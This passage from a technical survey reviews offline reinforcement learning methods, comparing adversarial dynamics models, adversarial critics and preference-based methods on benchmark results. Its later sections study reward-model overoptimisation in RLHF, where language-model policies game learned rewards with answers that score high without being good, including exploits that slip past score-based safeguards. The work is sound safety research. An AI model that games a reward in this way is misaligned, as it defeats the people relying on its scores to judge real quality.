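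ε₂ grows with ξ. ε₁ is the largest amount by which the trained model misses its pessimistic target anywhere in the imagined rollouts. Their method beat RAMBO on D4RL, and it was competitive with or better than other leading methods on datasets where RAMBO tends to do poorly.

However, this training uses only recorded transitions, so caution about other actions depends on how the network generalises. In the original problem, the worst model can be most pessimistic exactly where there are no data. If Qiao and colleagues' model generalises badly at C, ε₁ is large and the upper bound allows a large overestimate.

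Another way to limit pessimism is to compare policies instead of scoring them in isolation. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) describes ARMOR, a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that maximises

min over T in M of [V(π,T) − V(π_ref,T)],

where π_ref is a reference policy such as the controller already in use. Choosing π = π_ref makes the difference exactly zero in every model, so the best achievable minimum is at least zero. If the true dynamics lie in M, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one. A model that predicts disaster for everyone doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers both returns equally.

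### The policy as leader

When RAMBO updates the policy or the model, it treats the other as fixed. The policy therefore trains in the current model, although the model will change in response. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce ROMBRL, which treats the contest as a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader and the model as follower.

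Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the model's parameters, J(θ,φ) the return in the model, and φ* the follower's best response to θ. The leader's gradient is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ*/dθ).

RAMBO uses only the first term. The second term accounts for how the model responds to changes in the policy. If choosing C more often leads the model to lower its prediction for C, the policy update includes that reduction in advance. Computing dφ*/dθ requires second derivatives and the inverse of a very large matrix. Chen and colleagues approximate them so that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Their method took 31.9 milliseconds per epoch, compared with 28.1 for RAMBO.

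They also replace RAMBO's fixed weight with one that training adjusts. The model minimises

J + μ·(average KL(T_fit, T) over the dataset − ε),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two predictions differ. The multiplier μ rises while the average divergence is above ε and falls while it is below, but never below zero. An engineer therefore chooses how far the model may depart from the data instead of guessing a weight that produces the right departure.

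Chen and colleagues set ε to 10 in all their main experiments. For a model that predicts 18 numbers, this allows each prediction to shift by about one predicted standard deviation on an average recorded transition. The constraint applies only to the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit pessimism elsewhere.

They prove a guarantee of the same kind as Uehara and Sun's, and state that two lemmas in the earlier analysis of a similar objective are wrong. They also calculate how large ε must be for the true dynamics to lie in the allowed set. For continuous states, the calculation assumes that every recorded state-action pair occurs very many times. Sensor readings hardly ever repeat exactly, so the calculation gives little help in choosing ε for a real robot.

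### Adversarial models and well-made penalties

The main competing method in Chen and colleagues' experiments was MOBILE, a penalty method from 2023. MOBILE penalizes disagreement among an ensemble of models about the value of the next state, so disagreement about an irrelevant detail of that state adds little to the penalty. Chen and colleagues tested the trained policies on the standard tasks and on noisy versions, in which random noise perturbed each change of state by about 5%. They also tested them on a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion.

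| Method | Average, 9 noiseless tasks | Average, 12 noisy tasks | Average tracking error, 3 noisy tokamak tasks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL (adversarial model) | 92.8 | 77.7 | 47.1 |
| MOBILE (uncertainty penalty) | 95.9 | 70.7 | 155.5 |
| RAMBO (adversarial model) | 82.7 | 55.8 | 167.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning (no model) | 80.4 | 60.7 | 68.3 |

ROMBRL outperformed RAMBO throughout, but its results against MOBILE depended on the test. MOBILE led by 3.1 points in the noiseless column. That column is the most relevant to blind spots because the policy is tested in the same environment that produced the data, so the main danger is errors in the learned model. Noise changes the environment after training, which should favor a policy trained against unfavorable dynamics, and ROMBRL did have the advantage in the noisy tests.

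That advantage is also less certain than the averages suggest. One hopper dataset accounts for more than a third of the 7-point gap. MOBILE scored 79.6 on it with a standard deviation of 45.5 across random seeds, which suggests that one run failed badly while the others did well. The tables list three seeds, but an appendix gives five.

In the tokamak tasks, a policy had to make the plasma's rotation, its density and a measure of its pressure follow recorded targets. The simulator was a set of neural networks trained on data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The dataset had 111,305 transitions. Most of ROMBRL's lead comes from rotation, where its error was 10.6 and MOBILE's was 257.6. On density, ROMBRL's error was 60.0 and MOBILE's was 75.0. On pressure, the model-free method EDAC did best, with an error of 63.4 compared with ROMBRL's 70.9.

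All the methods used settings from a walker task without tuning for the tokamak, so MOBILE's penalty weight may have been wrong there. But someone working offline would have the same difficulty, and one fixed ε worked on both tasks. The other adversarial method, RAMBO, did even worse than MOBILE, so training the model against the policy doesn't by itself make a method easy to transfer.

Chen and colleagues compared three update rules on a single walker dataset. Plain alternation did worst. Letting the policy anticipate the model's response, with a fixed multiplier, helped only slightly, and the full method with a learned multiplier did much better. They conclude that the gain comes from anticipating how the constraint adjusts. But they did not test plain alternation with a learned multiplier, so the learned multiplier might account for much of the gain without any anticipation. The update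 order and the two learning rates also affect whether this kind of adversarial training converges.

The 2022 comparison also needs revising. MOPO's total of 413.4 came from another team's run. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 70.3 for MOPO over the twelve datasets, or about 844 in total, which is higher than RAMBO's 826. Much of RAMBO's original lead over penalties therefore seems to have come from a weak version of the penalty method.

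On this evidence, an adversarial model is a workable substitute for an uncertainty estimate, and a good choice if the environment may change after training. It has not outperformed a carefully designed penalty on the standard tasks. None of these experiments measured how often a policy reached a blind spot, so they can't show whether blind spots explain how well the adversarial methods perform.

### When the model and the policy cooperate

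The opposite approach is to train the model to *raise* the policy's return. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, start from a mismatch in ordinary practice: the model trains to be accurate on average, while the policy trains to earn reward. A model with a low average error can still be wrong in the few states that decide whether the policy succeeds. They therefore give both the same objective, which is the policy's return in the model under a modified reward,

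(1−γ) log r(s,a) + log [p(s′|s,a)/q(s′|s,a)] − (1−γ) log(1−γ).

Here p is the true probability of the next state, and q is the model's estimate of it. The middle term is negative when the model overestimates the probability of an outcome. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, if rewards are positive, this objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return for any model and policy.

A single decision shows how an optimistic model can be harmless. Suppose an action yields a return of 3 or 1 with equal probability, so its true average is 2. The best model under a one-step version of the objective weights each outcome by its return, giving probabilities of ¾ and ¼. The average return in this model is 2.5, which is too high. The modified score is

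¾·[log 3 + log(0.5/0.75)] + ¼·[log 1 + log(0.5/0.25)] = log 2,

which is exactly right. The penalty for distorting the odds cancels the optimism. Over many steps the bound can be looser.

Because p is unknown, the method trains a classifier to distinguish recorded next states from the model's predictions for the same state and action. If C(s,a,s′) is the classifier's estimated probability that a transition is real, then log[C/(1−C)] estimates the middle term, by the same density-ratio argument used for generative adversarial networks. The method then trains the model to predict next states that have a high value and that the classifier labels as real. Unlike a classifier that treats the policy's visits as negatives, this one compares each fake next state with a real one that followed the same state and action.

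The cooperation helped in a small grid world where random noise pushed the agent to neighbouring squares. In the learned model, the noise pushed the agent towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one trained by ordinary Q-learning with a perfect model. In another grid, the model was too coarse to represent obstacles correctly. The classifier detected the errors near the obstacles, and the agent learned to avoid those squares. Without the classifier term, the agent tried to go through a wall.

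For larger robot tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues removed the classifier term from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration and hurt performance. They still trained the model against the classifier, but the guarantee no longer applied. This version performed about as well as a standard model-based method on three locomotion tasks and better on four tasks with robotic hands. Some of the model's predictions were physically wrong in helpful ways. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it.

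Such a mistake does little harm when the agent can act in the real environment, because the classifier then learns from real outcomes to reject the false prediction. Optimism even speeds up this correction by leading the agent to places where it has something to learn.

Offline, the classifier is never trained on a real transition that follows C, so its output there is a guess, while the value term still pushes the prediction up. The lower bound holds only if the classifier is optimal, and it can't become optimal for an action missing from the data. Removing the classifier's term from the policy's reward, as in the robot tasks, would also remove a protection that matters much more without real runs. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning, citing earlier results in which a model trained to raise returns did worse offline than a fixed model.

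### Energy-based models and constructed negatives

A dynamics model can also learn from incorrect next states without competing or cooperating with the policy. An energy-based transition model assigns an energy E(s,a,s′) to each possible next state s′, and the probability of s′ is proportional to exp(−E). Training lowers the energy of the recorded next state and raises the energy of false alternatives, called negatives. The algorithm predicts by searching for a next state with low energy.

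Random negatives are usually so unrealistic that the model rejects them easily and learns little about small errors. Fang and colleagues construct harder negatives. They train an autoencoder to compress recorded next states into short codes, add noise to the code of the true next state, and move the noisy code in small random steps towards lower energy. They then decode the result and repeat the search among full states, which produces a plausible next state to which the model currently assigns too low an energy.

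These negatives are safer than presumed negatives drawn from the policy's visits, because each one is an alternative outcome of a recorded action, and the dataset contains the actual outcome. Any other outcome is wrong if the environment is deterministic, but in a noisy environment some negatives may be outcomes that could also have happened.

During policy training, the energy serves as a novelty score. The imagined rollout ends if the lowest-energy next state the search can find is above a threshold. Otherwise, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates. On the twelve walking and running datasets, the method averaged 80.8, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 67.7 for RAMBO, though MOBILE did better on some datasets.

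All the training examples, true and false, belong to actions in the dataset. Nothing fixes the energy of C's outcomes, so a false outcome may have low energy, and the rollout would then continue. Fang and colleagues prove a performance bound that assumes the ensemble's disagreement is a valid measure of error wherever the energy is below the threshold. This assumption is weaker than MOPO's, which requires a valid measure everywhere, but it still fails at an action whose energy and disagreement are both low while its prediction is wrong. Because the policy is not used to train this model, visiting such an action repeatedly does not raise its energy.

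## Training the critic against the policy

An agent without a dynamics model can still overrate an unfamiliar action, because its critic has to value every action the policy might pick. Many critics fit the recorded transitions about equally well but differ elsewhere, as dynamics models do. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) trains the critic to fit those transitions while giving the policy's actions low values. The method, ATAC, needs neither a dynamics model nor a novelty estimator.

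### The two objectives

Call the policy that collected the data μ. Let f(s,a) be the critic's value for action a in state s, and f(s,π) its average value for the actions that policy π would pick there. The critic trains to minimise

average over the dataset of [f(s,π) − f(s,a)] + β × Bellman error,

and the policy trains to maximise the first term.

In that term, a is the action μ took, so the term measures how much higher the critic's values are for π's actions than for μ's in the recorded states. Training can reduce it by lowering the critic's values for π's actions or raising them for μ's.

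The Bellman error keeps the critic's values consistent with the recorded rewards. The value of an action should equal the reward for that step plus γ times the value of what the policy does next, averaged over the possible next states. The Bellman error is the average squared gap between these two quantities over the dataset. If the critic values an action at 10, the reward is 1 and the discounted value of what follows is 7, the gap is 2 and its square is 4. A low Bellman error does little to constrain the value of an action that isn't in the dataset, because the critic can lower that value and keep the error small by also lowering its values for the steps that lead there.

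Cheng and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader, so each policy is scored after the critic has responded to it. A larger β limits how pessimistic the critic can be.

### Worst case compared with what?

ATAC's pessimism is relative because its critic makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with μ. Under absolute pessimism, the critic minimises the policy's estimated return plus β times the Bellman error, without comparing the policy with μ. ARMOR makes the same comparison as ATAC using dynamics models.

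The difference shows up in the earlier example, where the true returns of actions A, C and D are 1.0, 0 and 2.0. Suppose μ picked A 90% of the time, D 10% of the time and C never, for an average return of 1.1. Returns lie between 0 and 3, and with only one decision to make, the Bellman error is the squared gap between the critic's value and the recorded return. Solving both games with unlimited data gives these policies:

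| β | Relative pessimism | True return | Absolute pessimism | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 90%, D 10% | 1.10 | No preference among policies | Anything from 0 to 2 |
| 0.5 | A 85.5%, D 14.5% | 1.145 | A 45%, D 10%, C 45% | 0.65 |
| 2 | A 72%, D 28% | 1.28 | A 72%, D 28% | 1.28 |
| 10 | D 100% | 2.00 | D 100% | 2.00 |

At β = 0.5, the critic's penalty for contradicting the recorded returns is small. Under absolute pessimism, the critic lowers A's value further as the policy picks A more often. Once the policy picks A more than 45% of the time, picking it more often reduces the policy's total score. The policy picks C the rest of the time, since C already has the lowest possible value, and ends up well below μ. Under relative pessimism, the critic gains nothing by lowering A's value, because doing so also lowers the score of μ, which picks A most of the time.

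The two approaches agree when β is large enough, but the relative form doesn't require knowing in advance how large that is.

### Why the policy does at least as well as μ

Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the policy that solves the relative game has a return at least as high as μ's for every β ≥ 0. Write L(π,f) for the average of f(s,π) − f(s,a) and J(π) for the true return. The proof starts from a standard identity. If Q is the true value function of π, then

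L(π,Q) = (1−γ)[J(π) − J(μ)].

1. Assume that the critic's network can represent Q. Since Q has no Bellman error, choosing it would give the critic a total of L(π,Q). The critic f that it actually chooses has a total no higher than that, and its Bellman error can't be negative, so L(π,f) ≤ L(π,Q). The policy's score is therefore never more than (1−γ) times its true gain over μ.
2. Assume that μ is among the policies the agent can choose. If π = μ, the two parts of L cancel for every critic, so μ scores exactly zero.
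3. Assume that training solves the game. The chosen policy then scores at least as high as μ, which means at least zero. By step 1, its true gain over μ is at least zero too.

β matters only in step 1, where all that counts is that it isn't negative.

### What happens when an assumption fails

If the critic cannot represent the true values, a policy can score well even though its return is low. Suppose A, D and C lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 along some dimension of the action, and the critic can represent only straight lines. The recorded returns rise from 1.0 at A to 2.0 at D, so the line that fits them predicts 3.0 for C. At β = 25, the policy picks C every time. It scores about 1.1 above μ, but its return is 0, which is 1.1 below μ's. The return can fall even at β = 0, because any straight line gives the same average value to μ as to a policy that picks A 95% of the time and C 5% of the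 time, and that policy's return is only 0.95.

The second assumption fails if the policy network cannot reproduce what μ did. Every policy the network can represent may then score below zero, and the best of them may be worse than μ. Cheng and colleagues suspect this happened on eight D4RL datasets in which a simulated robot hand twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Four contain human demonstrations, and the other four ("cloned") also include runs by a policy trained to imitate them. No method in the comparison matched the data-collecting policy on any of the eight. On the human pen data, that policy scored 207.8, ATAC 53.1 and implicit Q-learning 71.5. On the human ball data, it scored 86.1, and every learned policy scored below 1. ATAC's policy takes only the current state as input and draws its action from a normal distribution, so it may be unable to reproduce a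 person's movements, which can depend on what they did a moment ago.

On the same four tasks, ATAC roughly matched or beat a trained policy when it learned from data that policy had collected, which suggests that the tasks themselves are not the obstacle. The cause could also be thin data, since *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the human demonstrations as covering narrow regions of states and actions. Plain imitation also failed on these demonstrations, scoring 34.4 on the pen task and 0.0 on the ball task, which either explanation would predict.

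Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient way to solve the game only for linear critics with a simple type of policy. In other cases, the guarantee weakens by however far training falls short of solving the game. Limited data weaken it further. With N recorded transitions, the learned policy may perform worse than μ by an amount that grows with √(d/N) and with βd/N, where d measures how complex the networks are. The guarantee therefore holds only when β is small compared with N, rather than for every β.

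A second theorem goes beyond matching μ and compares the learned policy with any policy that the data cover well. If β grows in proportion to N^(2/3), the learned policy's shortfall relative to that policy shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. This result also requires that the critic's network can represent the Bellman update (the reward plus the discounted next value) of any critic it might start from.

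### Imitation at β = 0

With β = 0, the rewards don't affect the critic. If π picks some action more often than μ does, the critic can give that action a low value and the others high values, which makes π's score negative. π can avoid this only by copying μ, as in the first row of the table above.

This is close to a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, whose critic also gives real samples high scores and generated samples low ones. The gap between the two average scores measures how different the two sets of samples are. In ATAC, the recorded actions are the real samples and the policy's actions in the same states are the generated ones. Both methods have to limit the critic, which could otherwise widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up its scores. ATAC does this by capping the size of the weights in each layer.

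As β increases, the recorded rewards have more influence, and the policy can depart from μ where those rewards support it. A discriminator trained on presumed negatives has no parameter like β.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) also lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones, but in its basic form it doesn't have this safe starting point. CQL trains the critic against whichever policy that critic values most highly, then derives the agent's policy from the critic. Without the Bellman error, any critic that values one action above the others increases that policy's advantage over the recorded actions, so training produces a critic that values all actions in a state equally, and the policy derived from it could choose any of them.

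### The 2022 results

Cheng and colleagues ran ATAC with ten random seeds on each of 24 D4RL datasets and reported median scores. For each dataset, they chose β from values between 0 and 256 by testing the policies in the simulator. They also built an absolute version that differs only in the pessimistic term and tuned its β the same way. In the table, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "replay" data come from the training history of such a policy, and "expert" means that half the data come from a fully trained policy.

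| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | ATAC | Absolute version | CQL | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 | 73.9 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 | 48.6 | 94.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 | 91.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 | 86.7 |
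| halfcheetah-random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 | not reported |

The two medium-expert rows are the best evidence for relative pessimism. On both, the absolute version scored below the data-collecting policy, even with its best β, while ATAC scored far above it. On the three replay datasets, the two versions finished within 3 points of each other. Results on the medium data were mixed. On the half-cheetah, ATAC scored 53.3 and the absolute version scored 36.8, again below the data-collecting policy (40.6). The two tied on walker2d, and ATAC trailed 85.6 to 94.8 on the hopper.

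ATAC's large leads over CQL on the replay data are less reliable. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues repeat the walking and running tests on an older release of the datasets, where ATAC scored only 21.8 on walker2d-medium-replay. Both comparisons use CQL's published score of 32.6, so at least one of them compares ATAC with a CQL result from a different release. Implicit Q-learning appears only in the newer comparison, where ATAC leads it by 18.6 points on walker2d-medium-replay and 7.8 on hopper-medium-replay.

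ATAC failed on halfcheetah-random, where it scored 3.9 against CQL's 35.4. Cheng and colleagues say that training had not converged at the learning rate they used for every dataset. Plain imitation scored 2.1, so ATAC did little better than copying random actions.

They also suggest tuning the method by starting at β = 0 and raising it until performance drops, so that no deployed policy is much worse than the old one. This looks feasible on the hopper datasets. On one of them, ATAC beat the data-collecting policy for every β from 0.01 to 10. But when they pooled all values of β, seeds and stages of training after the first hundred epochs, at least 30% of the policies for walker2d-medium-replay scored about zero. Some of those policies came from very large values of β or unfinished training, which a careful engineer would avoid. Still, performance can drop steeply, and with a real robot, the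 engineer would discover this by deploying a policy that makes it fall.

### Adversarial critics in 2025 and 2026

ATAC no longer leads these benchmarks. Its twelve walking and running scores average 68.4, about the same as RAMBO's 67.7 and well below the 80.0 of the penalty method MOBILE. On halfcheetah-medium, where ATAC scored 53.3, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 69.1 for an actor-critic that generates its actions with a consistency model, a faster relative of image-generating diffusion models. An ordinary imitation term keeps that method near the data.

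Recent comparisons often leave ATAC out. *AdamO* (2026) tests a new optimiser on six offline methods, including implicit Q-learning and ReBRAC, but not on ATAC. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) compares its method with eight others, including CQL and implicit Q-learning, and also omits ATAC. ATAC might still beat some of them, since it outscored CQL and implicit Q-learning on many datasets in 2022. Simpler methods have a practical advantage because nobody has to keep two competing networks in balance. Researchers have since applied the game between critic and policy to problems where the reward is also learned.

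### When the data contain preferences instead of rewards

In preference-based learning, a person looks at two recorded trajectories and says which is better, and a reward model r̂ learns to give the preferred one a higher total reward. This model replaces a hand-written reward, so the policy can exploit errors in r̂ as well as errors in the critic.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the reward model the follower in a Stackelberg game. Let V_r(π) be the return of π under a reward model r. The policy maximises V_r(π) − V_r(μ), and the follower chooses the r that minimises

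V_r(π) − V_r(μ) + λ × average over recorded pairs of |[r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)] − [r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁)]|,

where τ₀ and τ₁ are the two trajectories in a pair. If r̂ rates one trajectory 5 points above another and r rates it 3 points above, that pair contributes 2. The penalty compares differences because preferences reveal nothing else: adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory would leave every preference unchanged. If no recorded trajectory contains action C, the follower can lower C's reward at no cost.

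Computing V_r(π) directly would require running the policy. Kang and Oh avoid this by training a critic and deriving the reward from it, as the critic's value for an action minus its value for what follows. The adversary is then a critic much like ATAC's, except that it uses r̂ in place of recorded rewards and its penalty compares whole trajectories.

Given enough data, the learned policy provably comes within any chosen distance ε of the optimal one. This guarantee requires the available models to include the true reward, the true dynamics and the value function of every policy under every candidate reward. It also requires λ to exceed a coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under μ. The number of labelled pairs needed grows with C²/ε² and the number of unlabelled trajectories with 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes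 four times as many labelled pairs and sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories.

C can be enormous because it is defined over whole trajectories. If μ takes the optimal action half the time at each of 25 steps, C is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, although the ratio at any single step may be only 2. Kang and Oh cite earlier work proving that offline preference learning in general requires coverage of whole trajectories. Their main advance is an algorithm that people can run, since earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees required solving optimisation problems that are impractical with neural networks.

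Kang and Oh tested it on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with preferences generated from the simulator's true reward. The main baseline runs implicit Q-learning with the same reward model. The table gives success rates with 500 labelled pairs, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Adversarial method | Implicit Q-learning, same reward model | Implicit Q-learning, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button over a wall | 64.3% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
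| Turning a dial | 81.0% | 61.4% | 75.4% |
| Closing a box | 18.2% | 29.1% | 93.4% |
| Sweeping | 26.8% | 87.0% | 98.3% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 53.9% | 49.2% | 86.1% |

Each method won eight of the sixteen comparisons, which covered eight tasks at 500 and 1,000 labels. The adversarial method's average is higher because of the two button-pressing tasks, where the baseline almost always failed. Kang and Oh fairly describe the adversarial method's performance as comparable to the state of the art.

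A later test with only ten labelled pairs is less favourable. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversarial method averaged 51.6% on four robot-arm tasks, compared with 31.0% for implicit Q-learning on a learned reward model. On four walking and hopping datasets, however, the adversarial method averaged 21.5 and the baseline 65.3. Both methods had the same labels, so the shortage of labels alone doesn't explain the gap. The weight on the adversarial term may suit robot arms better than walking and hopping, but the comparison doesn't test this.

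### An adversary without a second network

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, find the same game in a small change to how language models learn from stored answers. In a common scheme, the program scores several stored answers to one question and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Each score includes a term that discourages the model from drifting far from a reference model.

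The change lowers the average by a small amount δ before subtracting it from each score. If the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the results are normally 0.5 and −0.5, and with δ = 0.1 they become 0.6 and −0.4. Adding 0.1 to the result for every stored answer is the same as adding a little imitation of the stored data.

Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this update solves a game in which a reward model is as pessimistic about the policy as the stored scores allow. The update needs no second network because every policy implies a reward model under which it would be optimal, so the language model's probabilities can define both the policy and the reward model. A larger δ increases pessimism and imitation, as a smaller β does in ATAC.

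With the shift, the guarantee no longer requires the stored answers to cover every policy the model might learn. The learned policy is nearly as good as any single policy that the answers cover, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n questions. The δ in the theorem is small, about 0.0044 for 10,000 questions with eight answers each.

The proof assumes that the last action fully determines the next state, which is true of text, where each new word is added to the words before it. It also assumes that the model can represent a blend of any two policies it can represent, which is harder to guarantee for a neural network. Finally, it assumes that the scores of the stored answers are correct. If a learned reward model gave a bad stored answer a high score, the pessimistic reward model would have to stay close to that mistaken score.

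## Retraining reward models on what the policy produces

Correcting a mistaken reward score requires a new label for the answer that received it. Such labels are fairly easy to get for language models, because an answer is complete once the model has written it, and a judge can assess it without a real run.

A language model is a policy that picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of the language model's answers, much as the offline methods did with pairs of trajectories. The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores R of two answers into a probability:

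P(first answer preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(R(second) − R(first))).

If the reward model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. The policy is then trained to produce answers that score higher. Its answers become less like the ones people compared, and some score well without being good. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls.

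### Four rounds with a simulated judge

An obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this under controlled conditions. To measure true quality throughout training, they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million. Each round had three steps:

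1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. A new reward model trained on these comparisons, alone or together with those from earlier rounds.
3. The policy trained for 6,000 steps to raise its score from the new reward model.

They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for all but one configuration, and regularly used the gold model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

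Their main plots show the gold score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made an answer, averaged over the trained policy's own answers. For the longest answers, which had 256 tokens, a divergence of 200 means that each token has become about 2.2 times as probable on average. The training reward included a penalty of 0.0001 per unit of divergence, or only 0.02 at a divergence of 200, which did little to stop the policy from drifting.

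In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, however Wolf and colleagues combined the comparisons. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for dynamics models also requires pooling across rounds.

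By the fourth round, the pooled set had four times as many comparisons as the other two, which may explain its lead. The runs that used only the latest comparisons are better evidence that refitting itself helps. Their reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons, as in the first round, but a later policy had written the answers, and that change was enough to prevent the collapse.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly improved on using the latest reward model alone. By the fourth round with 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling.

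The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, though average scores partly hid it. When Wolf and colleagues rescaled the learned and gold scores and compared their whole distributions, the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round. A policy that trains for long enough still reaches answers that the latest comparisons don't cover.

All the results on combining data come from runs in which the policy restarted each round from its original starting point. When it instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy sometimes writes, so a better reward model is of little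 use if the policy no longer writes good ones. Starting each round partway between the original starting point and the latest policy brought steady improvement on average, but did not rescue the worst seeds. A team that retrains its reward model should therefore keep a copy of the policy from before the overoptimisation.

The experiment used small models, with a gold model as the judge. The gold model applies the same standard to every pair, and its mistakes count as correct. Human judges can be inconsistent, and a clever bad answer may fool them too. So the results show that retraining brings a reward model closer to the labeler's judgments, which may also be wrong.

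### Labels from a checking program

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids human judges by using mathematics problems with known answers. Its reward model takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input, and estimates whether the solution is correct. After every policy update, the reward model trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution.

The policy itself generates the correct solutions. A rule-based program called Math-Verify compares each solution's final answer with the reference answer, and the algorithm picks a solution that the program accepts. In a test on labelled solutions, 345 of the 360 that the program accepted were correct. So were 204 of the 738 it rejected, because it often can't extract an answer in an unexpected format. If Hong and colleagues had used every rejected solution as a negative example, more than a quarter of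 those labels would have been wrong.

The negatives therefore come instead from a helper language model, which rewrites the accepted solution so that it leads to a wrong answer. The algorithm keeps the new version only if the program rejects it. The rejection alone is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but the instruction to make it wrong is a second reason to think so.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two small language models.

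| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Checking program alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Retrained reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(These are averages of the paper's scores on the individual benchmarks. Its printed averages for the first two Qwen rows, 54.93 and 38.91, do not match those scores.)

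With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's training reward rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on test problems collapsed, starting around step 120. With retraining, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Retraining also left the reward model's own accuracy on a separate test steady at about 89.7%.

Retraining prevented the collapse, which is somewhat surprising because the negatives never include the policy's own high-scoring mistakes. It probably worked because the two solutions in a pair differ mainly in their errors and final answer, so the reward model has to keep using these to tell the solutions apart. If the policy found a way to write wrong answers that the program accepted, those answers would be labeled correct in the training data, and the reward model would learn to reward them.

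Retraining the reward model scored only half a point higher than using the program's check of each answer directly as the reward. A learned reward model therefore adds little where such a program and reference answers exist. The comparison with the fixed reward model is more informative for tasks where a program can verify some answers but not all.

### Labels from the reward model itself

Some methods use no outside judge. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that training makes the policy better. After each policy update, they pair the new policy's answer to a prompt with the old policy's answer and label the new one as preferred. The reward model then trains on these pairs, mixed with others labelled by the original reward model.

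This is risky if the policy has raised its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Suppose the old policy writes an honest answer, the new policy writes an exploit that scores 2 points higher, and the label marks the exploit as better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the strength of a training update equals the probability the reward model gave to the opposite label. Here that is 0.12, so the update pushes the scores slightly further apart. A person who preferred the honest answer would supply the opposite label, which would push the scores together with a strength of 0.88.

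Shi and colleagues use two safeguards. They drop a pair if the current reward model scores the old answer higher by more than one standard deviation. They also save several versions of the policy during training and keep the one whose answers most often beat the old policy's. Both safeguards use the same reward model's scores, so an exploit that inflates those scores gets past both.

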